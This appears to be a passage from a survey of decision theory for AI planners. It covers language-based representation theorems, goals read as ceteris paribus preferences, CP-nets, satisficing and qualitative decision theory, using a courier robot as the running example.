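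2. If the route is not clear and the parcel is a lunch, take the long route.
3. If the route is not clear and the parcel is not a lunch, take the long route.
4. If the route is clear and the parcel is not a lunch, take the short route.

To compare two programs, the robot finds the highest rule that only one of them obeys, and prefers that program. For example, "short route" and "if lunch then short route else long route" both obey rule 1 and break rule 2. The robot prefers the longer program because it obeys rule 3, even though it breaks rule 4.

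The representation uses the four atoms as its states. Cancellation guarantees that each primitive can be given a weight in each atom so that a program's total weight determines its rank. If the long route always has weight 0, the short route can have weights of 8, −4, −2 and 1 in the order of the rules. These reproduce the robot's ranking because each weight is larger in size than all the later ones combined.

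What remains is to split each weight into a probability and a utility. For this, Blume and colleagues define an outcome as a primitive program run in a particular atom, such as "short route taken, road clear, lunch on board". They can then choose any positive probabilities and divide each weight by the probability of its atom to get the utility. Here are two ways to do it for the courier:

| Atom | Weight of short route | Probability if all atoms are equally likely | Utility of short route | Probability if all stakes are equal | Utility of short route |
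|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, lunch | 8 | 1/4 | 32 | 8/15 | 15 |
| Not clear, lunch | −4 | 1/4 | −16 | 4/15 | −15 |
| Not clear, no lunch | −2 | 1/4 | −8 | 2/15 | −15 |
| Clear, no lunch | 1 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/15 | 15 |

Either way, "if clear then short route else long route" has an expected utility of 9 and "short route" has 3. Rule 1 comes first in the description with equal probabilities because the most is at stake, and in the one with equal stakes because the robot expects a clear road and a hot lunch on more than half its trips. We cannot tell these descriptions apart from any choice among the 16 programs. Blume and colleagues acknowledge that they have no uniqueness result like the one Savage gets from his enormous set of acts. They add that talking about beliefs and desires makes sense here only if something outside their theory justifies the choice of outcomes.

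Adding coin tosses to the agent's language narrows the range of numbers that fit its preferences. If the language has programs such as "run *a* with probability 0.3, otherwise *b*", and the preferences are complete and satisfy the axioms, then the expected utility of each program is unique once a zero and a unit are chosen. Different combinations of probabilities and utilities can still produce those expected utilities. But coin tosses also make the axioms harder to satisfy. Suppose the courier still goes through its rules in order, now comparing how likely each program is to obey them. It will accept breaking rules 2, 3 and 4 for any increase, however small, in the chance of obeying rule 1. This violates A3, so the courier, which was an as-if maximiser over 16 programs, is no longer one when it can toss a coin.

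### Framing effects

Programs contain descriptions of events, and an agent may not realise that two descriptions fit the same event. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a 1982 experiment by McNeil and colleagues, who asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Some participants read that of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the post-operative period, 68 are alive after one year and 34 are alive after five. For radiation, the numbers were 100, 77 and 22. Other participants read the same information as numbers of deaths. Radiation was preferred by 18% of those who read about survival and 44% of those who read about deaths.

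In the formal version, "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are separate primitive tests, connected only if the agent's theory includes the connection. Without it, a person can satisfy every axiom and still choose differently in the two cases. The same can happen to a courier robot with separate tests for "clear" and "blocked". If its theory doesn't include "clear if and only if not blocked", the road is both clear and blocked in one atom and neither in another. The programs "if clear then short route else long route" and "if blocked then long route else short route" select different routes in those two atoms, so the robot may prefer one program to the other. Once an engineer adds the missing statement to the theory, those atoms disappear and cancellation forces the robot to be indifferent between the programs.

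This does not yet cover tests that are equivalent by logic alone. Few people would notice, for example, that "(*p* and *q*) or *r*" is equivalent to "not ((not *p* and not *r*) or (not *q* and not *r*))". Under the standard reading of "and" and "not", cancellation requires indifference between programs that differ only in which of these tests they use. To model agents that miss such equivalences, Blume and colleagues replace the atoms with arbitrary assignments of true and false to a finite list of tests. Some of the resulting states are logically impossible, with a test and its negation both true, but the theorems still hold, so an agent that is bad at logic can be an as-if maximiser.

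Blume and colleagues suggest measuring framing bias by the probability of the states in which two supposedly equivalent tests give different results. But an observer may be able to choose this probability almost freely, as in the courier example.

Experiments on games suggest that framing effects have sources besides people not knowing that two descriptions are equivalent. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, review studies in which the words for an action change how many people choose it. In one game, a person divides money among three people, either equally or unequally but with a larger total. People choose the larger total more often when it is labelled "more generous", and the equal split more often when it is labelled "more fair". Capraro and colleagues conclude that such labels activate moral concerns, and that no utility function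 over monetary payoffs can explain the results, even when combined with a different decision rule such as maximin. They therefore favour utilities that depend on how an action is described. The evidence is mixed for some framings, such as describing a gift as money that the giver chose not to take.

### Instructions that leave something open

Primitive programs in Blume and colleagues' language have no content, so nothing connects the program "deliver the parcel" to a delivered parcel. In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) use primitive actions of the form do(φ), which make the sentence φ true. A conditional action has the form "if ψ then do(φ)", with an optional "else". One of their examples is raising the minimum wage to $15. The action do(wage = $15) specifies the new wage but leaves open whether businesses close or automate, and two policy-makers may fill in these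 details differently.

Bjorndahl and Halpern represent this with a selection function, which takes the current state and a sentence φ and returns the closest state in which φ is true. The idea comes from Robert Stalnaker's analysis of sentences such as "if it had rained, the match would have been cancelled". They construct the selection function, the probabilities and the utilities from preferences, rather than taking the selection function as an input to their theorem.

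For example, suppose a courier robot's parcel is at the depot and the robot's language has the sentences "delivered" and "signed for". If the robot is indifferent between "deliver" and "deliver with a signature", but not between "deliver" and "deliver without a signature", it treats delivery with a signature as closer to the current state. If the robot doesn't care about signatures, the two kinds of delivery are tied, and the construction picks one arbitrarily.

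The theorem assumes complete preferences, cancellation and three further axioms:

- Centring makes the agent indifferent between doing nothing and making φ true only where it is already true. It ensures that the closest state to the current one is the current one.
- Under the axiom of sufficiently specific conditions, a vague instruction in a fully described situation is exactly as good as one of its more precise versions, and so is any instruction between the two in precision. This lets the observer read off how the agent resolves the vagueness.
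- Transitivity of closeness makes the pairwise comparisons fit together into one order.

Each constructed state is a pair of atoms, one for how things are and one for how they were before the action. These pairs also serve as the outcomes.

The second axiom is very demanding. Suppose the courier thinks there is an even chance that the customer will be home to sign. It would naturally value "deliver" somewhere between delivery with a signature and delivery without one, but the axiom requires "deliver" to be exactly as good as one of them. An engineer could fix this case by adding a test for whether the customer is home, so that the starting atom determines the outcome. But satisfying the axiom in general would require a test for everything that might affect an instruction's outcome.

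A cautious agent would treat a vague instruction as its worst version. Piermont and Pivato (2024), in *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences*, derive this behaviour from two axioms on complete, transitive preferences over descriptions. Under the first, a more specific description is never worse than a vaguer one that covers it. Under the second, if two descriptions are each strictly better than a third, then "one or the other" is also strictly better than the third. An agent that satisfies both axioms compares descriptions by their worst outcomes, as in maximin. For a parcel still at the depot, an observer could equally describe a cautious courier as an expected utility maximiser whose selection function always picks the worst delivery.

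In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) keep cancellation but replace closeness with a causal model, a set of equations that give each variable's value in terms of others. They infer that an agent expects one change to cause a second if it sees no benefit in also making the second. For example, a courier that is indifferent between "leave at nine" and "leave at nine and arrive by ten" either expects to arrive by ten or doesn't care when it arrives. The causal model is unique only if the preferences rule out the second possibility. The approach suits planning programs because they already store a description of what each action changes, which an engineer can compare with the inferred equations.

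### Plans with several steps

All of the actions so far have a single step. In *Sequential Language-based Decisions* (2023), Bjorndahl and Halpern add the form "do α, then do β". This complicates the construction, because the starting atom settles the tests at the beginning of a plan but not the later ones. In "walk to the café, then call a friend if it's open", the result of the test depends on the state that the first step produces.

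They therefore use trees as states. The root is the situation before the plan starts, and at each branching point the tree ranks all the atoms by closeness, which determines where any instruction leads from there. With two primitive sentences and two steps, there are four possible roots and five branching points, each with 24 possible orders. That makes 4 × 24⁵ trees, or almost 32 million. A state also records where a plan would lead from every point in the tree, including points the plan never reaches.

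The sequential theorem assumes only complete, transitive preferences and a version of cancellation. It doesn't need the axiom of sufficiently specific conditions, so it covers the courier that is unsure about the signature. It also covers much stranger agents, such as a courier that prefers "deliver" both to "deliver with a signature" and to "deliver without a signature", although every delivery is one or the other. This is possible because utilities may depend on the whole tree. Delivery with a signature can be worth 1 in trees where it is the closer result and 0 in the others, and likewise for delivery without one, so only "deliver" scores 1 in every tree.

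The probabilities are even less informative, because the proof gives every tree of a given depth the same probability, whatever the agent prefers. Agents therefore differ only in their utilities. Bjorndahl and Halpern concede that the cancellation axiom isn't very intuitive and hope to break it into simpler axioms. In the sequential version, the axiom also requires agents to treat logically equivalent instructions alike.

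### Constructed states and the agent's vocabulary

Some constructed states have no counterpart in the agent's language. Blume and colleagues imagine an investor with no tests who prefers $50,000 to 100 shares of Google, and prefers the shares to nothing. The given outcomes are $50,000 and nothing, and a primitive program must lead to one of them in each state. With a single state, the shares would be exactly as good as one of these outcomes. The representation therefore needs one state in which Google is a good investment and another in which it is a bad one, even though this investor can't express the difference. An investor who has a test for that difference can have the same representation.

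States that match the agent's vocabulary may still not match the observer's. In *Do You Know What I Mean?*, Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025) consider two traders, one who describes the price of oil in steps of $10 and another who uses steps of 100 yuan, worth $15. When the second trader says "between 500 and 700 yuan", that means $75 to $105, which the dollar trader can only approximate with a narrower range, $80 to $100, or a wider one, $70 to $110. If the dollar trader assigns probabilities, the translated statement gets a range of probabilities rather than a single one. Guerdjikova and colleagues prove that both languages can describe a single set of states if and only if there are translations that meet their consistency conditions. An owner whose idea of "late" doesn't line up with the robot's tests faces the same problem when comparing the robot's constructed utilities with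 their own.

More basically, these theorems start from a ranking of programs, which many symbolic agents don't have. The courier with four rules can compare any two of its 16 programs, but a planner that returns the first plan it finds doesn't compare plans at all. If an observer knows only which program the robot runs, some set of weights will always rank that program first, much as some utility function over histories fits any policy. To catch a violation of cancellation, the observer needs comparisons between programs that the robot doesn't run. The number of programs grows quickly, and with five tests and two primitives there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion. Blume and colleagues' basic theorem also applies to smaller sets of programs, which makes the axioms easier to check but leaves the probabilities and utilities even less constrained.

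## Goals as statements about preference

Most planning programs store goals rather than rankings of outcomes. A goal divides outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Before anyone can judge a planner by decision theory, they have to decide what preferences its goals express.

### Why a goal is not a utility of 1 or 0

The simplest way to turn a goal into a utility function is to assign 1 to every outcome that satisfies the goal and 0 to every other outcome. Wellman and Doyle (1991) reject this approach in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, using the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The monkey may get many bananas or few, good or bad, quickly or slowly. It may also slip on a peel along the way, or win the state lottery ten years later. Many outcomes with bananas are therefore worse than many without. If the monkey has no preferences beyond the goal,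 however, it is rational for it to ignore everything except bananas.

Even in chess, the goal of winning doesn't fully describe a player's preferences, because a player also cares about draws and about how much the game matters in a tournament. A chess program must also compare positions in which nobody has won yet, which requires something like the probability of winning from each position.

A weaker reading drops the numbers and requires only that every outcome satisfying the goal be at least as good as every outcome that doesn't. Doyle, Shoham and Wellman (1991) prove in *A Logic of Relative Desire* that this reading fails when an agent has more than one goal. For example, the courier robot might have the goals "parcel delivered" and "robot undamaged". The first goal makes a delivery that damages the robot at least as good as a day when it stays undamaged but delivers nothing, and the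 second goal makes the idle day at least as good as the delivery. The two outcomes must therefore be equally good, however minor the damage or urgent the parcel. The same argument works for any number of logically independent goals. Only achieving all of them or none of them can differ in value from the other outcomes, so achieving nine goals out of ten is no better than achieving one.

Some planners instead add a fixed amount of utility for each goal achieved. This lets them rank partial successes, but it assumes that a goal is worth the same whatever else happens. According to Wellman and Doyle, people ordinarily mean far less than this when they call something a goal.

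### Comparing outcomes with all else equal

Wellman and Doyle instead compare pairs of outcomes that differ only in whether a proposition is satisfied. The proposition is a goal if, in every pair, the outcome that satisfies it is at least as good as the one that doesn't. Having bananas is a goal for the monkey if having them is at least as good as not having them, both when the monkey falls and when it doesn't. This leaves open whether the bananas are worth a fall.

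To make this precise, one has to settle which outcomes match. Wellman and Doyle do so with an attribute framing, which is a choice of features by which to describe outcomes, such that no two outcomes have the same description. (They call it simply a "framing", and it is not the same as a framing effect.) An attribute framing is exact if every combination of features is a possible outcome. Let one attribute be whether the proposition γ is true, and let β stand for all the others. The definitions are then:

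- γ is a goal in the attribute framing if the agent finds (γ, β) at least as good as (not γ, β) for every value of β that makes both of them possible outcomes.
- γ is a strict goal if γ is a goal and "not γ" is not.

A strict goal therefore makes a difference to the agent's preferences in at least one matched pair. Without that condition, a proposition the agent doesn't care about is a goal, and so is its negation. Neither definition involves probabilities, cardinal utilities, or the commitment to act that usually comes with a planner's goal. Wellman and Doyle treat that commitment separately, as a matter of intention.

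Whether something is a goal can depend on how the attributes are framed. In Wellman and Doyle's example, three facts matter to a dog owner: whether she is wearing a raincoat, whether she is in the rain, and whether the dog has fleas. She prefers not to be in the rain and prefers the dog to have no fleas. She prefers to wear the raincoat if she is in the rain and not to wear it otherwise.

If these three facts are the attributes, "not in the rain" and "no fleas" are goals. Neither "wearing a raincoat" nor "not wearing a raincoat" is a goal, because the raincoat is a nuisance out of the rain, but the owner would get wet without it in the rain.

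This table replaces the attribute "in the rain" with two others, leaves out the dog, and uses "indoors" to mean "not out in the rain".

| Outcome | Wearing a raincoat | Indoors with a raincoat | Indoors without a raincoat |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the rain with a raincoat | yes | no | no |
| In the rain without a raincoat | no | no | no |
| Indoors with a raincoat | yes | yes | no |
| Indoors without a raincoat | no | no | yes |

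Each outcome still has its own description. To test whether "wearing a raincoat" is a goal, we compare rows that differ only in the first attribute. The only such rows are the two rainy ones, and the raincoat is better in the rain, so "wearing a raincoat" is now a goal. If the two new attributes were "in the rain with a raincoat" and "in the rain without a raincoat", the only such rows would be the indoor ones, and "not wearing a raincoat" would be the goal, even though the owner's preferences are the same.

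Wellman and Doyle prove that this is common. Suppose that in some attribute framing, neither a proposition nor its negation is a strict goal. Then either the agent is neutral about the proposition in every attribute framing, or the proposition is a strict goal in one attribute framing and its negation is a strict goal in another. The safeguard is that a goal in an exact attribute framing is a goal in all of them. The framing in the table isn't exact, since nobody can be indoors with a raincoat while not wearing one.

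This is a practical risk for anyone who writes a planner's goals. If an engineer considers only rainy days and gives the courier the goal "rain cover on", the planner will spend time fitting the cover in sunshine. Wellman and Doyle suggest three remedies. The dog owner's goal can include its condition ("out of the rain or wearing a raincoat"), name what the owner really wants ("staying dry"), or apply only when the owner is in the rain.

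Doyle and colleagues build the third remedy into a logic that also compares one condition with another. In their logic, an agent desires *p* over *q* if any outcome with *p* true and *q* false is at least as good as any outcome with *p* false and *q* true, provided the two outcomes agree on every feature irrelevant to *p* and *q*. A goal is a proposition the agent desires over its negation. The logic can also restrict the comparison to outcomes the agent still considers possible. Doyle and colleagues prove that if an agent does not desire *p* over *q* in general, there is some restriction under which it strictly desires *q* over *p*. Learning something can therefore change an agent's goals without changing its ranking of outcomes. For example, when the dog owner finds out that it is raining on the way to work, "wearing a raincoat" becomes a goal.

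### What a planner cannot conclude from its goals

A set of goals usually leaves many outcomes unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and the two are the same in every respect the goals don't cover. Wellman and Doyle prove that, in an exact attribute framing, all rankings compatible with the goals agree on these comparisons and no others.

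As the number of goals grows, the share of pairs of outcomes they leave unranked rises quickly. Two independent goals allow four combinations of success and failure, and they determine a preference in five of the six pairs of combinations. They don't determine one between achieving only the first goal and achieving only the second. Ten goals allow 1,024 combinations but determine a preference in only about 11% of the pairs, even when everything else is the same.

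When several plans achieve every goal, the planner's choice between them comes from its search method, as with the courier's two routes. If no plan achieves every goal, the goals often don't determine which one to give up. The designer has to add preferences between competing goals. (Uncertainty widens the gaps, because goals then have to rank probability distributions over outcomes.)

Achieving a goal can also lower expected utility. Suppose the courier carries something fragile, and its owner assigns these utilities:

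| | Parcel intact | Parcel broken |
|---|---|---|
| On time | 1 | 0.1 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0 |

"On time" is a strict goal because arriving on time is better than arriving late, whether or not the parcel breaks. This comparison holds all else equal, but the courier's speed also affects whether the parcel breaks. If the courier drives fast, it will certainly arrive on time, but it has a 0.2 probability of breaking the parcel, so the expected utility is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it drives slowly, it will certainly arrive late with the parcel intact, which has a utility of 0.9. A planner whose only goal is "on time" will therefore drive fast, even though driving slowly and missing the goal has higher expected utility.

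A third problem arises when planners split goals. A common search method turns "A and B" into the subgoals A and B, and "A or B" into a choice between them. Doyle and colleagues show that the parts may not be goals. Their counterexample ranks *p* and *q* together best, neither second, *p* alone third and *q* alone worst. A customer could have this ranking after ordering a wardrobe that comes in two boxes, one with the panels and one with the fittings. The customer wants both boxes, but would rather have neither than have one blocking the hallway. "Both boxes delivered" is a goal, but neither "panels delivered" nor "fittings delivered" is, because either box makes things worse when the other is missing.

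Splitting the goal does no harm if the courier is sure to deliver both boxes. But if something interrupts the plan, a planner that treats each box as progress will deliver the panels even after learning that the fittings are out of stock. Splitting an "or" goal can also fail. A customer who needs one spare part is happy to get it from either of two warehouses but doesn't want to pay for two. "A part from the first warehouse" is therefore not a goal in itself, because the customer doesn't want it if the other part has already arrived. A planner that keeps both subgoals on its list, rather than stopping after one delivery, can send the customer an unwanted second part.

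Joining goals is safer than splitting them. Doyle and colleagues prove that if two goals are simple conditions on separate features, then achieving both and achieving either are also goals. Wellman and Doyle add that achieving both may still fail to be a goal when outcomes are described with different attributes. They conclude that designers whose planners create subgoals are making further assumptions about preferences and should state them, not that planners should stop creating subgoals.

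### Turning the statements into numbers

Many decision-making programs need a number for each outcome. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie and Doyle, 2002) gives an algorithm that computes these numbers from ceteris paribus preferences. Such a preference favors having a feature over lacking it, or one feature over another, when everything else is equal. The algorithm works for any finite set of yes-or-no features, as long as the preferences are consistent.

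The first step is to write each outcome as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit for each feature that the preferences mention. Suppose the four digits record whether the courier is charged, clean, on time and carrying an intact parcel. The preference "intact and late over on time and broken" becomes xx01 ≻ xx10, where each x can be 0 or 1 but must be the same on both sides, so it covers four comparisons, such as 0001 ≻ 0010 and 1101 ≻ 1110.

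The algorithm then draws a graph with a point for each outcome and an arrow from the better to the worse outcome in each comparison. If the arrows form a loop, the preferences contradict each other. Otherwise, any assignment of numbers to the outcomes that decreases along every arrow is a utility function for those preferences. McGeachie and Doyle describe four ways to find one. In their example, outcome A is better than B, C is better than D, and D is better than both E and F. The example also includes an outcome G, which is not part of any comparison.

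| Outcome | Longest path leading down from it | Number of outcomes below it | Longest path in the graph minus the longest path leading down to it | Position in one list that respects the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

All four numberings are correct, but they differ on most of the comparisons that the preferences did not settle. A ranks below C in the first two, ties with it in the third and ranks above it in the fourth. G, about which nobody expressed any preference, is joint worst in the first and joint best in the third.

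The numbers are also only ordinal. Under the first numbering, a coin toss between C and E averages 1, the same as D. Under the second, the toss averages 1.5 and D is worth 2. Expected utility calculations using these numbers would therefore give different answers depending on which method the programmer picked. *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (McGeachie, 2002), a master's thesis with the same title as the joint paper, states that it does not deal with expected utility because it considers no actions with uncertain results. The algorithm gives a planner numbers to compare, but none of the cardinal information that the courier's owner needs to choose between the short and long routes.

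Its worst-case cost is exponential in the number of features. McGeachie and Doyle give four preferences over four features that arrange all 16 outcomes in a single chain:

xxx1 ≻ xxx0, xx10 ≻ xx01, x100 ≻ x011 and 1000 ≻ 0111.

In the same way, 30 preferences over 30 features produce a chain of more than a billion outcomes, and the algorithm may have to follow the whole chain. This doesn't prove that every method must be slow, since reading each string as a binary number gives the same ranking immediately in this example. McGeachie and Doyle left open how hard the general problem is.

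McGeachie's thesis reduces the computation by dividing the features into groups whose preferences don't depend on one another. Each group gets a small utility function, and the total utility is a weighted sum of these. With 20 features, a single graph has over a million points, whereas five groups of four features need only five graphs with 16 points each. The method treats features as independent until two preferences show otherwise. For example, if someone wants an umbrella in bad weather but not in sunshine, "umbrella" and "sunny" have to go in the same group. A preference that involves several groups limits the possible weights.

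### Conditional preference networks

In both the umbrella and raincoat examples, a preference depends on another fact. Conditional preference networks, or CP-nets, represent this dependence directly. In *CP-nets* (2011), Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues define them as diagrams with a point for each feature. An arrow from one feature to another means preferences about the second may depend on the first. Each feature also has a table that ranks its values for each combination of values of the features that point to it, with everything else equal.

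Their smallest example has two features, soup and wine, and an arrow from soup to wine. The table for soup ranks fish soup above vegetable soup. The table for wine has two lines: with fish soup, white is better than red, and with vegetable soup, red is better than white. These three statements are enough to rank all four dinners:

1. Fish soup with white wine.
2. Fish soup with red wine.
3. Vegetable soup with red wine.
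4. Vegetable soup with white wine.

The wine table ranks the first dinner above the second and the third above the fourth. The second and third dinners both have red wine, and the second is better because it has the preferred soup, fish. So fish soup with the wrong wine beats vegetable soup with the right wine, although nobody stated that soup matters more than wine. This priority follows from reading the soup preference as "all else equal". The raincoat example has the same structure, with an arrow from the weather to the coat, so a CP-net ranks all four outcomes in the table above without redefining the attributes.

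Larger networks generally leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Boutilier and colleagues add a main course, with meat better than fish. Fish soup is better before meat, and vegetable soup is better before fish. The network now ranks every pair of the eight possible dinners except one. It doesn't determine whether fish with the right soup and wine is better than meat with the wrong soup and the wrong wine for that soup.

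CP-nets make it easy to find the best outcome, provided the arrows don't form a loop. A program gives each feature that depends on nothing its best value, then follows the arrows and chooses the best value for each remaining feature given the choices already made. This takes time proportional to the number of features. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses this method to display medical records. A doctor's preferences determine which scans and notes to show together, and when a reader enlarges one image, the system keeps that choice fixed and finds the best arrangement of the rest.

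Comparing two outcomes is much harder. In a network without loops, outcome A is better than outcome B exactly when a series of single changes turns B into A, with each change an improvement according to one of the tables. Searching for such a series is a kind of planning. Even without loops, the problem is NP-hard, according to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), so no known method solves every case efficiently. When loops are possible, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2014) prove this in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* by translating problems from STRIPS, a classic planning language, into questions about CP-nets. A planner that uses a CP-net to choose between two results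 may therefore face a second planning problem as hard as the first.

A program that only needs to list outcomes in an order consistent with a CP-net can do so quickly, using a method from Boutilier and colleagues. But neither CP-nets nor McGeachie and Doyle's algorithm accounts for risk.

### Goals as thresholds

On all of these accounts, a goal is a partial description of a fuller ranking. Herbert Simon had proposed a different reading in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). In his model, an agent sets an aspiration level, a threshold between satisfactory and unsatisfactory results, and takes the first option it finds that meets that level. This is known as satisficing. One of Simon's examples is a homeowner who will accept any price of at least $15,000.

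One objection is that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even though both are above the threshold. Simon replied that the seller may never have to choose between them, because offers often arrive one at a time and the seller must accept or refuse each one before seeing the next. A threshold also reduces the work of searching. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game could be played in about 10²⁴ ways. In two trial positions, looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one required examining fewer than 100 variations.

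An agent can also use thresholds to weigh several values at once without an exchange rate between them. Someone comparing jobs can set minimums for salary, climate and prestige, and accept a job that meets all three. The thresholds rise if satisfactory options are easy to find, but if such options are hard to find, the thresholds fall or the agent looks for new options.

Simon's main argument is that agents generally don't know what resources further search would take or how much weight to give each value. If they knew both, one could calculate how long they should search and what they should choose. On this view, the agent has no utility function, so the threshold can't be a shortcut for maximising one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* traces a wide range of later theories of how agents choose, and how they should, to Simon's proposal to fit rationality to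 an agent's information and computing power.

Wellman and Doyle agree that calculating expected utility often takes too much computation, and they value goals partly because a planner can easily check whether it has reached one. But they apply Simon's point only to the decision procedure, and keep utility theory to describe what the agent is trying to achieve. Without such a description, they could not tell a good threshold from a bad one. If the homeowner's threshold is $5,000, for example, the homeowner can satisfice correctly and still sell the house for far too little.

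Simon conceded part of this. He wrote that to decide which of two procedures is more rational, we usually have to construct a broader standard that treats both as approximations. In an appendix, he showed that the seller's best threshold on each day is the price the seller can expect to get by refusing that day's offers and setting the best thresholds afterwards. If a house that doesn't sell today must sell tomorrow, for either $12,000 or $18,000 with equal probability, today's threshold should be $15,000. But Simon pointed out that this calculation requires the probabilities of all later offers. A seller who doesn't know them will start with a high threshold and adjust it as offers come in.

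The two readings lead to different planners. Suppose the courier's goal is to arrive by noon, and it finds a plan to arrive at 11:55. A satisficing planner stops searching. On Wellman and Doyle's reading, the goal doesn't specify whether arriving at 11:30 would be better, so the designer has to justify stopping by the time and computation that further search would take. If no plan gets the courier there by noon, the satisficing planner can relax the deadline or look for other routes, while Wellman and Doyle's planner needs more information about the owner's preferences.

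I think Wellman and Doyle's reading suits the courier better, because its owner usually has preferences beyond the goal. The owner who delivers hot lunches can tell the engineer that 11:30 is better than 11:55, and can complain about a planner that ignores the difference. Simon's reading is stronger when nobody has the fuller ranking yet. As he put it, an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Doyle and Thomason's client was in much the same position, and gave up on retiring at 60 after seeing what it would involve.

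## Choosing under uncertainty without numbers

Goals and CP-nets rank outcomes, but a planner also has to choose between actions whose results it cannot predict. In the 1990s, several AI researchers tried to replace probabilities and utilities with two rankings, one of states from more to less likely and one of outcomes from better to worse. The courier robot's owner could provide both without numbers by saying that arriving on time is better than arriving late, arriving late is better than getting stranded, and the short route is more likely to be clear than blocked.

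### Planning for the most normal case

In *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory* (1994), Craig Boutilier proposed a logic that ranks possible worlds both by how much the agent prefers them and by how normal they are. "If A, then ideally B" is true when B holds in the most preferred worlds where A holds, and "If A, then normally B" is true when B holds in the most normal worlds where A holds. Unlike goals interpreted as "all else being equal", these statements concern only the top-ranked worlds where A holds.

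To derive its goals, the agent starts with the facts it knows and adds whatever normally holds given those facts. It then finds the most preferred worlds consistent with both. Its goals are the things that are true in those worlds and that it can bring about. Fine weather, for example, is never a goal because the agent can't bring it about.

The short route is normally clear. In the best worlds where it is clear, the courier takes it and arrives on time, so "take the short route" is a goal. If the radio reports a blockage, the road is blocked in the most normal worlds that fit the report. In those worlds the courier can at best arrive late, so "take the long route" becomes the goal. The courier's goals change with its information while its rankings of worlds by normality and preference stay the same, which is an advantage over a fixed list of goals.

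However, the derivation leaves out worlds in which the road is unexpectedly blocked, so the courier takes the short route even for the owner of the spare parts, who should send it the long way. The courier's goal would be the same if a blocked road meant that a bridge had washed out and the robot would fall into the river, because this is still the worst outcome in the less normal case. Boutilier's logic can also express maximin, under which the courier would take the long way to avoid the river, however unlikely the fall.

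In *Specification and Evaluation of Preferences under Uncertainty* (1994), Sek-Wah Tan and Judea Pearl combine defaults about what normally happens with conditional desires, such as "prompt delivery is desirable if the parcel is a lunch". Their program uses both to work out which of two actions its owner would prefer in a given situation. Each desire compares worlds with all else equal, so the owner can state many small preferences instead of ranking whole worlds. But the program compares actions only by the results the agent considers believable, so it leaves out surprising ones, such as a bridge having washed away.

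### The act that is more likely to do better

A natural repair is to consider every state. Write [*f* > *g*] for the set of states in which act *f* has a better outcome than act *g*. The rule is then:

prefer *f* to *g* if [*f* > *g*] is more likely than [*g* > *f*].

This likelihood rule needs only the two rankings. If every outcome is either a success or a failure, it also agrees exactly with expected utility, because with success worth 1 and failure 0, the difference between the expected utilities of *f* and *g* is P([*f* > *g*]) − P([*g* > *f*]). An agent with one all-or-nothing goal can therefore choose correctly without numbers if it can tell which of the two events is more likely.

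With three outcomes, the rule can lead to the wrong choice. The short route does better than the long one with probability 0.9 and worse with probability 0.1, so the courier takes it no matter how bad it is to be late. The rule may also fail to produce a best act, for example when the courier has three routes and there are three equally likely traffic patterns.

| | Pattern 1 | Pattern 2 | Pattern 3 |
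|---|---|---|---|
| North | on time | late | stranded |
| Middle | late | stranded | on time |
| South | stranded | on time | late |

North does better than Middle in patterns 1 and 2, Middle does better than South in patterns 1 and 3, and South does better than North in patterns 2 and 3. The courier therefore prefers North to Middle, Middle to South, and South to North, so whichever route it picks, it prefers another. Money pumps exploit cycles of this kind. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent between the three routes, because each route yields each outcome with probability 1/3 and they all have the same expected utility.

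### Savage's axioms with rankings only

In *Qualitative Decision Theory*, Didier Dubois, Hélène Fargier and colleagues (2002) investigated how much of Savage's theory survives if an agent has only rankings. They still require strict preferences to be transitive and outcomes to rank the same way whatever event the agent considers. They also keep a version of Savage's sure-thing principle, by which states where two acts have the same outcome don't affect the choice between them. They don't require the agent to rank every pair of acts. Because they work with finitely many states, they also drop Savage's axiom about arbitrarily improbable events.

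They then add ordinal invariance. Suppose *f* is better than *g* in exactly the states where *f*′ is better than *g*′, worse in exactly the states where *f*′ is worse, and equal in the rest. Then the agent must prefer *f* to *g* if and only if it prefers *f*′ to *g*′. Its preference therefore can't depend on how much better one option is in a state, or on the particular outcomes.

Ordinal invariance leads directly to the likelihood rule. Suppose one bet pays a prize in the states where *f* does better than *g*, and another pays the same prize in the states where *g* does better than *f*. In every state, the bets rank in the same order as the acts, so the agent must prefer *f* to *g* exactly when it prefers the first bet to the second. For Savage, preferring the first bet means considering [*f* > *g*] more likely than [*g* > *f*].

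Suppose we no longer assume that the patterns are equally likely, only that patterns 1 and 2 together are more likely than pattern 3, and that patterns 1 and 3 together are more likely than pattern 2. The courier then prefers North to Middle and Middle to South, so transitivity requires it to prefer North to South. But North does better than South only in pattern 1, so pattern 1 must be more likely than patterns 2 and 3 combined.

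Most probability functions violate this requirement, including the one for a fair die. If every state has some probability, a function satisfies it only when each state is more probable than all the less probable ones together, as with 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15. (The two least probable states may tie.) Dubois and colleagues prove that, with at least three outcomes of different value, their axioms require a different kind of likelihood, comparative possibility, in which an event is only as plausible as its most plausible state. With a single plausibility ranking of the states, the agent prefers *f* to *g* if *f* does better in all of the most plausible states in which they differ.

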